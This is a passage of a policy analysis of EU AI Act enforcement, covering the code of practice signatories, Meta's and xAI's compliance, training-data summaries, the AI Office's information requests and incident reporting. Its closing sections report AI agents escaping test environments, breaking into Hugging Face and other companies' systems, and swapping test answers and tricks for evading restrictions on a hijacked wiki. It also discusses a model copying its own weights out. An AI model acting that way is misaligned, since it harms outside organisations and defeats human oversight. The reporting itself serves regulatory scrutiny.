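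The official list of signatories has become shorter. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* counted about 26 companies when the Commission first published the list on 1 August 2025. The Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in its version of 1 August 2026, with xAI mentioned separately both times. The list was the same in September.

Between April and August, eight names disappeared from the list of signatories: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta joined the list, and none of the large developers left it.

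The Commission has not explained the removals. The companies may have withdrawn, as they were free to do at any time. Or the Commission may have removed them because they did not develop general-purpose models, since only providers and potential future providers can sign. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a table compiled by AIAL, a research group in Ireland, provides weak evidence for this second explanation. It lists the training-data summaries the group found and the models for which it thinks one is missing, and none of the eight companies appears in either list. But Dweve and Open Hippo are also absent from both lists and are still signatories, so having no known model can't be the whole explanation.

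The timing suggests that the list of signatories was tidied before enforcement began. The code offers an easier way to prove compliance, which is no use to a small consultancy that has no model of its own and therefore none of the duties. Whatever the reason, the fall from 28 names to 21 doesn't mean that major developers were abandoning the code.

No major Chinese developer is on the list. DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax and Alibaba are all absent, as is the American chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases models.

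### xAI's partial signature

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In the statement quoted by Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions over-reach.

Part of this objection is to the Act itself, which still applies to a company that declines to sign a chapter. The European Commission says xAI will have to show compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". For systemic risk, though, xAI has the same commitments as any other signatory.

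Signing only the Safety and Security chapter may be a sensible choice for xAI. Without an agreed standard, it is hard for a company to prove that it assessed a risk with "state-of-the-art" methods, and this chapter supplies one. It is easier to show that a company has published a summary or written a copyright policy. By leaving out the other two chapters, xAI also avoids the code's specific copyright commitments.

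Little is publicly known about xAI's alternative means of compliance. Maynard, who built a dataset of training-data summaries, found in July 2026 that xAI had described its training data in a paragraph of prose instead of using the Commission's template. AIAL later found summaries for two xAI models, Grok 4.5 and Grok Voice Think Fast. The company's technical documentation is confidential, and the Commission has not said whether it considers xAI's approach adequate. The Commission investigated Grok's harmful outputs under the Digital Services Act, so that case does not show whether signing only part of the code changed how xAI was treated.

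### Why Meta refused

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that this would hold back frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them, a concern some European chief executives had raised.

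The complaint about scope has some substance. The code adds the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report, neither of which Article 55 mentions. Defenders of the code usually reply that a regulator can't check a duty as general as "mitigate systemic risks" unless companies write down what they are doing, and that a company which dislikes the code's method can propose another. Kaplan did not identify in his quoted statement which measures he thought went too far, so it is hard to judge the objection in more detail.

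### How Meta has shown compliance since

Meta has published several documents that could serve as its alternative to signing the code. For Muse Spark, the first of its 2026 Muse models, it filled in the Commission's template for summarizing training content. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 8 April 2026 as the date the model reached the EU market and names its Irish subsidiary as the provider. Meta answered "No" to the template's question about whether the provider has signed a code with commitments to respect copyright opt-outs.

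Meta must then describe its own measures for respecting such opt-outs. It replies only that its policy is to provide information about its web crawlers (programs that collect web pages) in its developer centre, which it links to. It gives the same link in the field for the most relevant domains it crawled. Readers would have to look elsewhere to learn which opt-out signals Meta honours. The summary is more informative about the general sources of the data: publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts, licensed material, user interactions with Meta's AI, and synthetic data.

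Meta has its own framework for systemic risk, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta first tests a model and assigns it a risk level of "critical", "high" or "moderate or lower". It then adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether to release the model.

The Commission has not said whether Meta sent it a gap analysis, but public documents are enough for a rough one. The comparison of responsibility for risk uses the four roles that the code requires a company to assign, as described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

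| Subject | What the EU asks for | Meta's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | The Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological, cybersecurity, loss of control |
| Report on each model | The code requires a Model Report to the AI Office before release | Meta publishes a preparedness report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" |
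| Responsibility for risk | The code requires risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance | The board oversees compliance, two named officers run the process, and an internal governance team reviews it |
| Serious incidents | The Act requires a report to the AI Office "without undue delay" | "reporting critical incidents as appropriate" |

Meta comes close to the code on responsibility. The largest gap is harmful manipulation, which is not among the three areas its framework covers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also discusses content safety and the model's general behaviour, but Meta treats these as outside the framework. It would therefore have to explain to the Office how it manages manipulation as a systemic risk.

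The row on incidents matters less than it may seem. Meta has a legal duty to report whether or not it judges a report appropriate, and it may well have a separate procedure for the EU. A company's global policy is poor evidence that it meets a specific European duty.

Meta's approach is more open than the code in one respect, because Meta promises to publish its preparedness reports, apart from passages it redacts, whereas the code's Model Reports are confidential. The reports can contain unwelcome findings. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states that the model had reached the "high risk" level before the company added safeguards, although not for loss of control. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model. Other developers publish safety reports too, including signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company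 can sign the code and still publish such reports.

Publishing the weights of Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October 2026, would probably affect the company's duties under the Act much less than Constantin suggested in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026). Constantin wrote that Meta had not said whether it would publish them, and that this choice decided what it owed under the Act. But the open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as Constantin had explained a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Muse Wonder very probably belongs to that class, since Meta's chief AI officer says it matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work. The exemption could still help Meta with smaller models such as Muse Glimmer, whose weights it has published.

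Meta has published evidence on training data and systemic risk. There is no public evidence of what Meta has told the Office privately, or of whether the Office has accepted that information.

### Did companies outside the code comply less?

Training-data summaries allow a partial comparison because every provider must publish them. AIAL gave each summary it found two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness.

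| Provider | Position on the code | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Signed | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | Signed | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Signed | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Signed one chapter | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Meta | Refused | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Tencent | Has not signed | Hy3 | C+ | C |
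| ByteDance | Has not signed | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | Has not signed | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Meta's grades are the same as Anthropic's, and Tencent's are the same as Google's. Only DeepSeek's transparency grade is clearly lower. The best and worst grades in AIAL's full table don't separate signatories from non-signatories either. Pleias, a signatory, has the best grades, but the Swiss AI Initiative, which has not signed, is close behind. Microsoft's Phi-4 has the worst grades.

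Signatories were no faster than other providers to publish summaries, at least at first. When Maynard updated the dataset in July 2026, seven providers had used the official template. Three of them (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed the code, and four, including Meta, had not. The signatories that had not yet used the template included Anthropic and Mistral, which had both published summaries by December.

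AIAL also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none. All of them belong to signatories: 14 to Google, six to Anthropic, four to OpenAI and the rest to others. This probably reflects where the researchers looked rather than worse compliance by signatories. Alibaba, one of China's largest developers, has no entry in the table, so the list is probably incomplete for companies outside the code. Some of the 46 may also count as versions of an older model, which would give their providers until August 2027 to publish a summary.

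Signing made no obvious difference in these comparisons, but they cover only one duty, the easiest for outsiders to check. The signatories may have done much better on the confidential documents, which the code describes in far more detail.

### The Signatory Taskforce

One benefit of signing is access to the Signatory Taskforce, where only companies that signed can discuss with the AI Office how to apply the code. The Office chairs the taskforce, which aims to ensure that companies interpret the code consistently. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and member list in a document called the Vademecum.

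Companies that sign the code can choose whether to join the Signatory Taskforce. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, the Commission said that most signatories had joined.

At the group's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, for example, the Office explained how companies could study the use of their models after release to find risks that earlier tests had missed, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Office also went through a measure on web crawlers in the copyright chapter. Signatories must let rightsholders find out which crawlers they use for training and how these follow robots.txt, a file that lists the pages of a website that crawlers should not visit.

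The most important topic was the "marginal-risk" clauses in some safety frameworks. These clauses allow a company to develop a more capable model than it otherwise would if a competitor has released, or is about to release, a dangerous system, on the argument that the company's own model adds little to the existing danger. But several companies could each use such a clause to justify following the others. The Office told the signatories that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

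That is useful guidance for a company deciding what to put in its framework. Members hear it directly and can argue with it, whereas Meta has to rely on published summaries. Otherwise, the group's known output is modest. CADE Project's account of the July meeting mentions discussions and an overview of current initiatives, but no joint decision or new text.

The Commission also publishes guidance that anyone can use. Its October 2026 study of responsibility for risk analyses one commitment in the code, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into a checklist. A company that hasn't signed the code could use the same checklist for its gap analysis, so the advantage of being in the Taskforce is mainly early access and a chance to influence how the Office interprets the code.

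### Did non-signatories face more formal action?

The first chance to test the Commission's warning came in late August 2026, when it sent its first formal information requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests about safety and security had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received a request but did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

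Virkkunen's explanation partly fits the Commission's promise. A company that had already explained its practices was less likely to receive a formal request, and signatories had more chances to do so. But her criterion was dialogue with the Office, so a signatory that avoided its questions could still have received a request, while a cooperative company that had not signed might not have.

The requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies. The official list of signatories then had 22 names, including xAI, so at least nine of the recipients had not signed any chapter. Many more providers are outside the code than inside it, so this does not show that the Commission singled out non-signatories. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wrote to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Signatories could easily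 meet those criteria too.

Without the names, nobody outside the Commission can calculate what share of each group received a request. The Commission also has not announced that it demanded access to any company's model because the company had not signed. The public evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes the Commission's warning that non-signatories "may" face more requests.

### Did signing protect OpenAI and Anthropic?

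The Commission scrutinised both OpenAI and Anthropic even though they had signed the code. After AI agents from both companies broke into outside organisations' systems, the Commission demanded answers about the risks of their models, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of the two companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked them for more details in November. By early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal cases against both, although it had not opened any.

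These events are consistent with the Commission's promise to centre its supervision of signatories on the code, since it never said it would ignore a serious incident. We can't tell whether signing led to gentler treatment for the two companies. To find out, we would need to see how the Commission responded to a similar incident at a company that hadn't signed, but the questions it is known to have asked after the break-ins went to two signatories.

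Signing may have made OpenAI and Anthropic easier to question. Both had committed to giving the Office a Safety and Security Framework. After an incident, the Office can compare that framework with what the company did and ask about any difference. If a company has not signed, the Office may first have to find out what the company's rules were.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy and safety organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify those claims, and to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also asked for full enforcement of both the code and the Act, which would give signatories less room to rely on good faith alone.

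## What did the first formal information requests ask?

On Monday 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose AI models. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission has published neither the requests nor the names of the recipients, so outsiders have to rely on descriptions from officials and from Mätzler, the lawyer whose firm represents providers.

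### Form and deadline

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them "not as simple as the title may suggest". He infers from them that the Office expected providers to have prepared for enforcement by checking whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, drafting the documentation and appointing an EU representative. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

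Most of the questions have little to do with any particular incident. AFP's report, published in The Star as *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), connected the requests with the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. The timing fits, and the break-ins may well have influenced the security questions, but the Office would have wanted to know whether companies had written their documentation even without them. AFP also described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, though the Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach to send a request.

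Each request had to set a deadline, but the European Commission did not announce how long it gave. Under its procedural rules, which had been in force for two weeks, the period starts on the next working day after a company receives the request, so a company that received one on 24 August counted from the 25th. A company that wants an extension must ask before the deadline passes and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

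Companies must answer digitally, with a qualified electronic signature, and an answer counts as received only when the Commission acknowledges it. If a file contains a virus or does not open, it counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

### The safety questions

Two days after the requests went out, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office's safety questions were about whether companies had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. She said the main concern was how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model.

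Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer can't stop them by blocking an account, and can't recall the copy. An AI could also steal weights, for example if a model working as an agent inside the company copied its own to an outside server. Article 55 expressly requires providers to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, so the Office had a clear legal basis on this point.

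The Office also asked how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The answers would help the Office judge the quality of a company's testing. Evaluators who can only use the public version of a model may never see what it can do without its filters, and their findings improve safety only if the company acts on them. A company could object that it has no duty to let outside evaluators in, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not mention them.

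The remaining questions were about how companies monitor the use of a model after its release. The Office had discussed this with signatories of the code five weeks earlier, at the July meeting of their taskforce. Companies that had not signed the code were not included in that meeting, so for some of them the formal request may have been the first time the Office raised the subject directly.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests covered three topics (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Under security, she included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euractiv's report of the August interview mentions theft but not containment.

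The two subjects overlap, since a model that can't reach outside computers can't copy itself to one. But the difference matters for judging how quickly the Office reacted. If it asked about containment in August, it formally demanded information about the problem behind the summer's break-ins within about three weeks of gaining the power to do so. Virkkunen may also have described the same questions with a new emphasis, because escaping agents were a widespread concern by October.

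### The training-data summary

Much of the copyright strand concerned the training-data summary, in which each provider must publicly describe the content it used to train a model. Recital 107 of the Act says the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. In *How to train your GPAI model*, the law firm Slaughter and May expected the summary's template to become a "key battleground". Developers had become more reluctant to disclose their data as competition grew, while copyright holders had long wanted them to disclose more.

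The Commission published its template in July 2025. According to *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, an assessment by Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own version, the template covers every stage of training, from pre-training to the final adjustments to a model's behaviour. It sorts data by source. The accompanying notice recognises interests beyond copyright, including privacy, academic freedom, consumer protection and fair competition.

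Open Future, a think tank, objects mainly that the template accepts broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets. Open Future had wanted exact figures. A company can select the correct range and still give readers little idea of how much of the data came from, say, newspapers.

The template also requires companies to list the 10% of scraped web domains from which they took the most content. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this requirement. A company that scraped two million domains would have to list 200,000 of them, and a photographer whose pictures were on one of the other 1.8 million could not tell from the list whether the company had used them. Authors' and publishers' groups complained in 2025 that providers did not have to name specific domains, which was true for most domains but not for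 those that supplied the most content.

Many of the early disclosures did not even meet this standard. The think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were releasing new models without following the template. It quoted the model card (a short technical description) for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which listed types of data such as synthetic data and material from Google's business operations and workforce. The list did not show how much of each type Google used or which websites it scraped.

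*How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, found no published training data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and argued that well-funded companies should be able to produce one. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was questioning whether the leading companies' vague disclosures complied with the Act.

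By July 2026, Google and OpenAI had used the template, which closed some of the most obvious gaps before the Commission could fine anyone, but xAI still had only a paragraph of prose.

A formal request can make a company explain a missing or incomplete summary, but it cannot add to what the template requires. The Commission could ask for the exact figures that Open Future wanted if it needed them to assess compliance, but the answers would go to the Commission, not the public. A novelist trying to find out whether a company trained a model on her books would learn nothing more unless the company also published a better summary.

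### From informal queries to formal requests

The Office had first asked companies about copyright informally. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the companies that received formal copyright questions included those that had not replied and those that had not published a training-data summary.

This followed the order the European Commission had announced, with dialogue first. It was also the first time the Office could put pressure on companies that ignored it. In the spring of 2026, a company could ignore an email about copyright without risking a fine, but in August it risked one if it left a formal request unanswered.

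A missing summary may be lawful, because older models and their later versions have until August 2027. To decide whether a company is in breach, the Office may need to ask when the model first reached the EU market and which pre-training run it came from. Only the company can reliably answer the second question, and it risks a fine if its formal answer is misleading.

Under the same exception, a company whose models are all old could object that the Office has no compliance to assess until August 2027. The Office would reply that it cannot take the models' age on trust. The Office's argument seems stronger, at least for questions about dates and versions, but it is weaker for a demand to see the whole copyright policy.

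### Who received what

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two strands of requests, one on safety and security and one that "focuses more on copyright and transparency issues" (Agence Europe, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Reports disagree about which strand went to "more than 30" companies. According to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, a spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models.

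| Account | What "more than 30" refers to | Who received the safety questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euractiv, 26 August | Companies asked about copyright | Some developers, including some of the most advanced models |
| Borak, 26 August | All recipients | Does not separate the strands |
| The Star, 2 September | All recipients | Does not separate the strands |
| Cornelißen, 13 September | All recipients | Does not give a separate number |
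| Mätzler, 2 December | Gives no number | Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions |

These accounts can all be true. If 32 companies received copyright questions and six of them also received safety questions, then 32 is both the number in the copyright strand and the total. If the six were not among the 32, the total would be 38, which is still "more than 30".

It is much less likely that all of these companies received the detailed safety questions. The chairs of the code's Safety and Security chapter expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have to follow it, far fewer than the more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's account also suggests a common set of questions with an additional part for the largest models. The AI Office therefore probably asked most recipients only about copyright and transparency, and a much smaller group about safety. Some developers of very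 large models may have received only the safety questions, if they had already published their summaries and answered every informal query about copyright.

Virkkunen said that the Office had left some providers out of the safety strand because it had already been in very close dialogue with them for months. Cornelißen, again citing Agence Europe, writes that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office. A company whose models worried the Office a great deal could therefore have received no request in August because it was already answering questions by other means.

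This makes it hard to guess which developers received the August requests. The Commission confirmed that it was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not say whether either had received one. Euronews reported in October that the Office had sent requests to both after the break-ins, but they may not have been among the first recipients. Some Chinese developers probably received requests, since Borak mentioned Asia, none of the major Chinese developers had signed the code, and several release models that Europeans use. But Japan and South Korea also have developers, and the Commission has not said which Asian countries it meant.

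### Does silence have to follow a second request before a fine?

According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a new one, and the company risks a fine if it still doesn't reply. Elisabetta Righini of Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, and the wording of the Act supports that reading.

The title of the August requests probably explains some of the confusion. In several areas of EU law, including competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but it must not lie if it replies. The Commission adopts a formal decision if it wants to compel an answer. The AI Omnibus introduced this distinction for the AI systems that the Office supervises, but Article 91, which governs requests to providers of models, does not contain it.

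| | Request to a model provider | Simple request about an AI system | Decision about an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| For which answers must the letter warn of a fine? | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Incorrect or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
| Must the letter mention the right to go to court? | No | No | Yes |

As the second row shows, a model provider must answer a request completely, while a company answering a simple request about an AI system may leave things out if what it writes is correct and not misleading. The difference arises because Article 91, in the European Commission's edition, also requires a warning about incomplete answers. In this respect a request to a model provider resembles the binding decision, whatever the Office calls it.

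Article 101, as the European Commission publishes it, allows a fine if a provider does not comply with an Article 91 request. It does not require a reminder, a second request or a decision first. Christoph also writes that providers that fail to respond face fines under this article. The procedural rules do not add a second step either. They require the Commission to adopt a decision when it demands access to a model for testing, but not when it requests information.

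A company that had ignored one of the August requests could still argue against a fine. Article 91 requires the letter to warn of fines for bad answers but does not require a warning about fines for silence. The company could say that it read "simple request" in the usual sense and believed a reply was voluntary. This would not remove its duty to answer, but the Commission can fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, and that would be harder to prove if the Commission's own title had caused an honest misunderstanding. If the letter also said that the company had no obligation to reply, as a simple request about an AI system must, a fine for silence would be very difficult to defend in court.

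A second request would therefore be sensible, though the law does not require one, because it would remove any doubt about whether the company had to answer. Euractiv may have been describing how the Commission intends to proceed.

The Commission also could not fine a company the day after it missed a deadline, because it would first have to open proceedings and hear the company. If the company supplied the missing documents in the meantime, it would probably receive a smaller fine, or none, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement.

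### Replies and follow-up

The Commission has not published any of the replies or said how many companies answered on time. By 6 December 2026 it had announced no findings from the August requests and no fines for failing to answer them. In her October speeches, Virkkunen described what the Office had asked but did not say what it had learned.

Anthropic and Mistral both published their training-data summaries between July and December, which is a small clue to what the requests asked. If these companies received requests, those may have prompted the summaries. But the start of enforcement on 2 August could have prompted them without a request, and both companies may have been working on them for months. AIAL's list of 46 models that it believes still need a summary suggests that the requests, even if they helped, had not solved the problem by then.

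Each request restarted the five-year period in which the Commission can fine the recipient for the conduct under investigation. If a recipient broke the rules in early August 2026 and stopped before the request arrived, the Commission would have until late August 2031 to fine it. The Commission would have longer if it took another step in the case before then.

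## What did the AI Office do after AI agents broke into outside systems?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems, mostly while the companies were testing the agents. An agent is a model that carries out tasks, for example by running programs or visiting websites, without a person directing each step. The AI Office talked to OpenAI and Anthropic, then sent both companies formal information requests in October. As of 6 December, it was still assessing their replies. It had not opened formal proceedings against either company, although Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to.

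### The duty to report serious incidents

A provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. This duty already applied before August 2026. Only the Commission's power to fine companies was new that month, although Euronews reported in September that the reporting duty had also taken effect then.

Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company's server and reads a few files may have caused none of these. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the law is not entirely clear about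 how serious an incident must be.

The code of practice is more precise. Its Safety and Security chapter also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each kind of incident:

| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
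| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If an agent breaks into another firm's network on 1 June and its developer notices on 20 June, the report is due on 25 June, 24 days after the break-in. A developer that rarely checks its logs therefore gets more time to report, although it may have neglected its separate duty to keep track of incidents.

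The first report can be incomplete, but the company must update it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then send a final report within 60 days. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle to the EU's data breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the Commission will follow it in practice. Companies have good reason to wonder, because the Office can use a report to decide what to ask next.

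OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Safety and Security chapter, committing to these deadlines. A company that took five weeks to send a report due in five days would struggle to argue that it had reported without undue delay.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents were involved in three of the main incidents. In May they used RubyGems, a site where programmers download software packages. The site suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to carry out "harmless tasks" and gather public information. Independent researchers concluded that the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

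Also in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Cornelißen places the site in Graz, Austria, though most of the press called it German. The agents left about 18,000 messages there, swapping answers to test questions and tricks for getting past their restrictions, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Nobody has shown that they stole anything or caused measurable damage.

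The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more serious. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. AFP wrote of two models, while Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes a collective of model instances that shared ways to attack. Both can be right, because a company can run many copies of one model at once.

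OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, pointed out that another of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. This mix of released and unreleased models affects whether the AI Act applies, which the next section covers.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the exercise.

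### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission in July

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. It published an account on 16 July and reported the attack to the police, but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The Commission had heard from OpenAI by then. On 31 July, an official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed it of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Euractiv later reported that OpenAI had also notified the Office of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had to learn of the breach from a company blog post therefore seems wrong, at least for the Commission.

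The official gave no dates, so it is unclear how early the warning came. The attack became public on 16 July and OpenAI's part in it on 21 July. If the official meant the first date, OpenAI told the Commission before Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. If the official meant the second, the Commission may have had only a few hours' notice.

The code's five-day deadline doesn't settle the matter either. If OpenAI first realised its models were involved when it read Hugging Face's account on 16 July, its report was due by 21 July, the day of its own announcement. The report was due sooner if staff had noticed before then. The official's remark is consistent with OpenAI having reported on time but doesn't prove that it did.

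OpenAI reported the breach, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters thinks the Act's exemption for testing before release probably means the incident did not have to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not be covered. A cautious company would report in such a case, since an unnecessary report costs much less than a fine.

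Less is known about Anthropic. The official confirmed that the company had told the Commission before its 30 July announcement, but didn't mention a formal incident report. For a regulator, a completed report template is very different from a phone call because the template asks for specific information, such as the chain of events and the company's response.

At this stage the Commission responded by talking to the companies. The official said they would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission could not have sent a binding request that day because its powers began two days later. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, but neither company is known to have received one then.

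### The wiki report and its missing date

Researchers Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they had discovered the takeover of the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters published their findings on 4 September.

OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and said that more transparency was needed about such events (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). According to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), the company had stayed quiet for weeks and confirmed the events only after Reuters reported them.

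On Monday 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have indeed received an incident report." He said the Commission was looking into it and had seen "many losses of control recently", but would not say when the report had arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

If OpenAI sent the report in August, the Office knew about the wiki before the public did and kept the information confidential, as the Act generally requires. If OpenAI sent it over the weekend of 5 and 6 September, the Office may have learned from Reuters about something OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. The Commission could have given the date of the report without revealing any trade secret, so its refusal is hard to justify by confidentiality.

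The report may not have been about the wiki. Reuters, AFP and the Belgian news agency Belga, in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), all understood Regnier to mean that it was. But on 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have been referring to the earlier report on Hugging Face, or Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI had not reported the incident before the press did. The agencies' reading is more natural, since reporters had asked Regnier about the wiki, but the Commission has not publicly resolved the contradiction.

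If the report was about Hugging Face, it probably did not mention the wiki. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two events were unrelated and that a report on Hugging Face would not have included the wiki. This is open to dispute, because the code asks companies to describe patterns that they can reasonably connect to a serious incident, including near misses, and Nolan found that the events on the wiki "closely paralleled" those that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases, agents used an outside website in ways that OpenAI had not intended, so a regulator trying to understand the July attack would surely have wanted to know about the wiki events in the spring.

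OpenAI has a better argument about the deadline. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the code's deadlines applied, if any. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies this as a gap in the rules, because a model can behave in ways nobody intended without causing the kind of damage that triggers a deadline. Such an incident may still be an important warning, because the next agents to coordinate on a public website might use it to plan something worse.

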